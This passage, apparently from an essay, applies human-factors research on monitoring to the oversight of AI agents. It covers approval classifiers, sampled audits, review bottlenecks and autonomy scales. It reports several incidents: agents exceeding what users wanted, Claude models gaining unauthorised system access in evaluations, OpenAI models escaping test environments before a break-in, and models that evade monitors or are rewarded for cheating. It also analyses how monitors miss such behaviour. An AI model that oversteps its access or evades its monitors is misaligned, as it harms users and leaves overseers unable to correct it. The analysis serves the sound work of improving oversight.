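The filter on its own stopped 8.5% of 10,000 harmless commands from the company's own staff. Adding the reasoning step cut these false alarms from 850 to 40, or 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed dangers from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These figures come from an earlier version of the system than the one used in the experiment with testers.

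This is the same pairing of alarm and checker that Sorkin and Woods analysed, except that the checker is also a machine. The false alarms the checker removes matter less here than they would in the control room, because an unnecessary refusal only makes the agent retry once and doesn't affect the user.

In most of the misses, the classifier recognised that a command was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not mean that it can overwrite the shared copy. Only the user knows what the request meant, so this row of an interdependence table would go to the user, as the contractor's schedule went to the operator. A question such as "May I overwrite the shared copy?" might use that knowledge better than a prompt that shows a line of code, although Anthropic has not published a test of this.

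The company also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and another model graded the harm.

Auto mode also creates the takeover problem Bainbridge described. A user who has heard nothing for two hours is suddenly asked to judge an agent that has just been refused three times. The user first has to find out what the agent was doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This agrees with the advice to automate less where errors do more harm, but the testers' 13.6% suggests that these reviews need more than the usual prompt.

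### Everything runs and people audit a sample

The monitors in Anthropic's April update mostly checked activity after it had happened. The output monitor flagged 1.2% of its traffic, and a second monitor, which also read prompts, flagged about 1%. Further software discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarised the rest, so that about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. Across both monitors, people read around 50 complete runs a week.

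Out of a hypothetical million exchanges a week, the prompt monitor would flag 10,000, the filter would keep 500 of those, and a person would see 30 summaries. Most of the alarms that reach a person may be real, but each step can lose a real event. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later steps left them out of what researchers saw, probably because those steps focused on signs of more catastrophic behaviour.

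These audits do not interrupt anybody, and they can reveal a pattern across many runs that no single user would notice. But they suit only reversible harm, and reviewers who read only flagged runs learn little about what the monitors miss. Anthropic's researchers checked for such misses in the company's training and testing by spending tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they had selected without using the monitors' scores. They found few important misses, but reading by hand will rarely find events that occur once in a million runs.

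### Thirty thousand agents

One Anthropic platform has had about 30,000 agents running at once. If each agent asked for approval every ten minutes and a person took five seconds to answer, 250 people would have to spend all their time answering. If each agent finished one run a day and reviewers read 50 runs a week, they would read one run in 4,200. The fan-out formula is not reassuring here, because it counts only the agents that ask for help.

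Reviewing the agents' output is a similar problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company, as an example of Amdahl's law. The law states that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

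Suppose that writing code takes 70% of a team's time and reviewing it takes 30%. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 2.7 times faster, and review now takes 81% of the time. To speed up the job much further, the team has to shorten the review. Faster writing therefore puts pressure on reviewers, even if the code is no worse than before.

By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing tasks for training its models faster than the company could vet them. A person had to judge each task that the automated review flagged, and problems accumulated faster than people could fix them. During a freeze of about a month, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they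 should have. In those cases, the software had acquired and analyzed the information correctly, but a person made the wrong decision.

### Scales for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a scale that starts from the user's role. It has five levels, which correspond only roughly to the ten:

| The user is | What the agent does | Nearest of the ten levels |
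|---|---|---|
| An operator | Helps when the user asks | 1 to 4 |
| A collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | None |
| A consultant | Leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences | None, though 5 is closest |
| An approver | Works alone, and asks for consent at risky or agreed points | 5 at those points, 7 or higher between them |
| An observer | Works alone, with an emergency stop for the user | 7 or higher |

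The scale describes collaboration better than Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which have no place for it. It also treats autonomy as the designer's choice rather than a measure of the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still have a user who approves every step.

This scale is less useful for monitoring because it describes the user's relation to the agent and leaves out the monitor. Auto mode makes the user an approver, but a classifier decides when the user has anything to approve. Two products at that level could have very different classifiers, and how much harm reaches the user's files depends on the classifier. The four stages can describe this difference because they give the classifier its own profile.

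Anthropic's index of September 2026 uses automation levels to measure how much of the company's AI research its models do. At the index's level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. By the company's count, in which its own models did the rating, 26% of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. The ten levels describe one system, whereas the index reports the share of all work at a given level, which is more useful for following a trend. But a monitoring engineer also needs to know what "supervision" means, because it could describe level 5 of the ten, where a person must approve each experiment, or level 7, where the person reads about it afterwards.

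### Which stage failed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The two-month delay shows that no prompt alarm reached anyone who understood it, but not which stage failed. The log may have been missing, a monitor may never have read it, a reviewer may have dismissed a flag, or someone may have lacked the authority to act on one. Each failure would need a different repair, and better monitors would fix only one of the four. Other incidents in 2026 are easier to trace to a particular stage.

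**Acquisition** failed at Anthropic for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting switched off logging. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Acquisition is the worst stage to lose because auditors have no records to read afterwards. A simple test for feeds of that size that never raise an alarm would have revealed the gap.

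**Analysis** failed in Anthropic's safety evaluations, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that outside partners ran. The earliest incident Anthropic initially found dated from April 2026, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months when the company began to review the transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day because it had already found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample afterwards.

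The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company's review began two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems a fair description of those months, though a later sample might have included an incident by luck. Anthropic found that its first review had missed an incident from January. It then rescanned about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to a second stage of analysis. No staff could read that many, so at this scale even the search for missed incidents depends on the kind of software that may have missed them.

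Monitoring failed at several stages in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had aimed its monitoring of reasoning mainly at programming agents and less at research workloads, which left a gap in acquisition and analysis where the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Not acting on a sign that someone has seen is a failure of decision selection. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier.

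Correct pieces of information can be hard to connect, as the days after the attack showed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests from internal accounts, but nobody saw a connection until 20 July, when investigators matched credentials among the agents' files to those stolen from Hugging Face. An ordinary security tool raised the alarm that started the investigation, which is a good argument for keeping feeds that do not depend on reading an agent's reasoning.

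### A process that responds to being watched

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote about aircraft, missiles and reactors. A valve behaves the same whether or not an operator is watching it, so an engineer can measure a monitor's hit rate in tests and expect roughly the same rate in use. Developers, including OpenAI, report that some AI models can evade monitors. The stages still describe how people and machines divide the work, but this makes the reliability figures that the design procedure needs less trustworthy.

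Suppose a monitor catches 89% of harmful actions in tests where every harmful action is an honest mistake. If 30% of the harmful actions in real use come from an agent that avoids the monitor, and the monitor catches only 20% of those, the real hit rate is 0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × 20%, or 68%. The developer would still believe it was 89%, because the monitor misses the actions that would correct the estimate.

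Anthropic has a partial answer, which is that a misbehaving model would probably give the monitor more than one chance. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each of *n* independent opportunities, the chance that it does so exactly once is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* at each of *n* independent opportunities, its chance of misbehaving exactly once is largest when *p* = 1/*n*. That chance is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as opportunities increase. So even a model that tried to misbehave exactly once would more often misbehave either not at all or at least twice. This argument is correct, but a second chance to catch the model helps only if the monitor's mistakes are independent. A monitor that catches 60% of bad actions would then have an 84% chance of catching at least one of two. If the same blind spot hides both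 actions, the chance stays at 60%.

Monitoring can also change the monitored process for the worse. When Anthropic added a classifier to its training tasks, it modified the design to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection. Control room designers don't face this problem, because a reactor doesn't learn from its alarms. For AI training, the monitor's effect on the monitored system should be one of the primary criteria, along with its effects on people.

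Security guards have always had part of this problem, because burglars learn where the cameras are. Varying the sample and keeping several independent feeds help in both cases. But copies of one model share the same training and may share the same tendencies, whereas a burglar does not usually tell every other burglar what he has learned.

### Findings tested on AI oversight and findings carried over

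Most of what human factors research could teach the designers of these systems comes from other kinds of work:

| Finding | Evidence from the monitoring of AI agents |
|---|---|
| People approve too readily | Tested: the experiment with 1,053 testers |
| Detection falls as a session goes on | Tested in the same experiment, but with a possible difference between fast and slow testers |
| People and software make overlapping mistakes | Follows from the totals of that experiment |
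| Reviewers dismiss correct alarms | Observed at Anthropic, without a comparison |
| Rare events are easier to miss | Carried over: the experiment did not vary how common dangerous commands were |
| More automation makes failures harder to handle | Carried over |
| One person can supervise only so many machines | Carried over from robots and drones |

The tested findings come from one company's study of its own product, so an outside team should repeat the study. That team could also measure how often people refuse harmless commands, which the company's study did not do, with almost no extra work.

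The test of the routine–failure trade-off suggested for the control room would also work here. One group of programmers would use auto mode for some months, and another would keep the prompts. But the baseline is only 13.6%, so the prompts may already have left people with too little skill for auto mode to reduce it much.

Anthropic's method changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run. A company could insert such tests into ordinary work too, the way airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.
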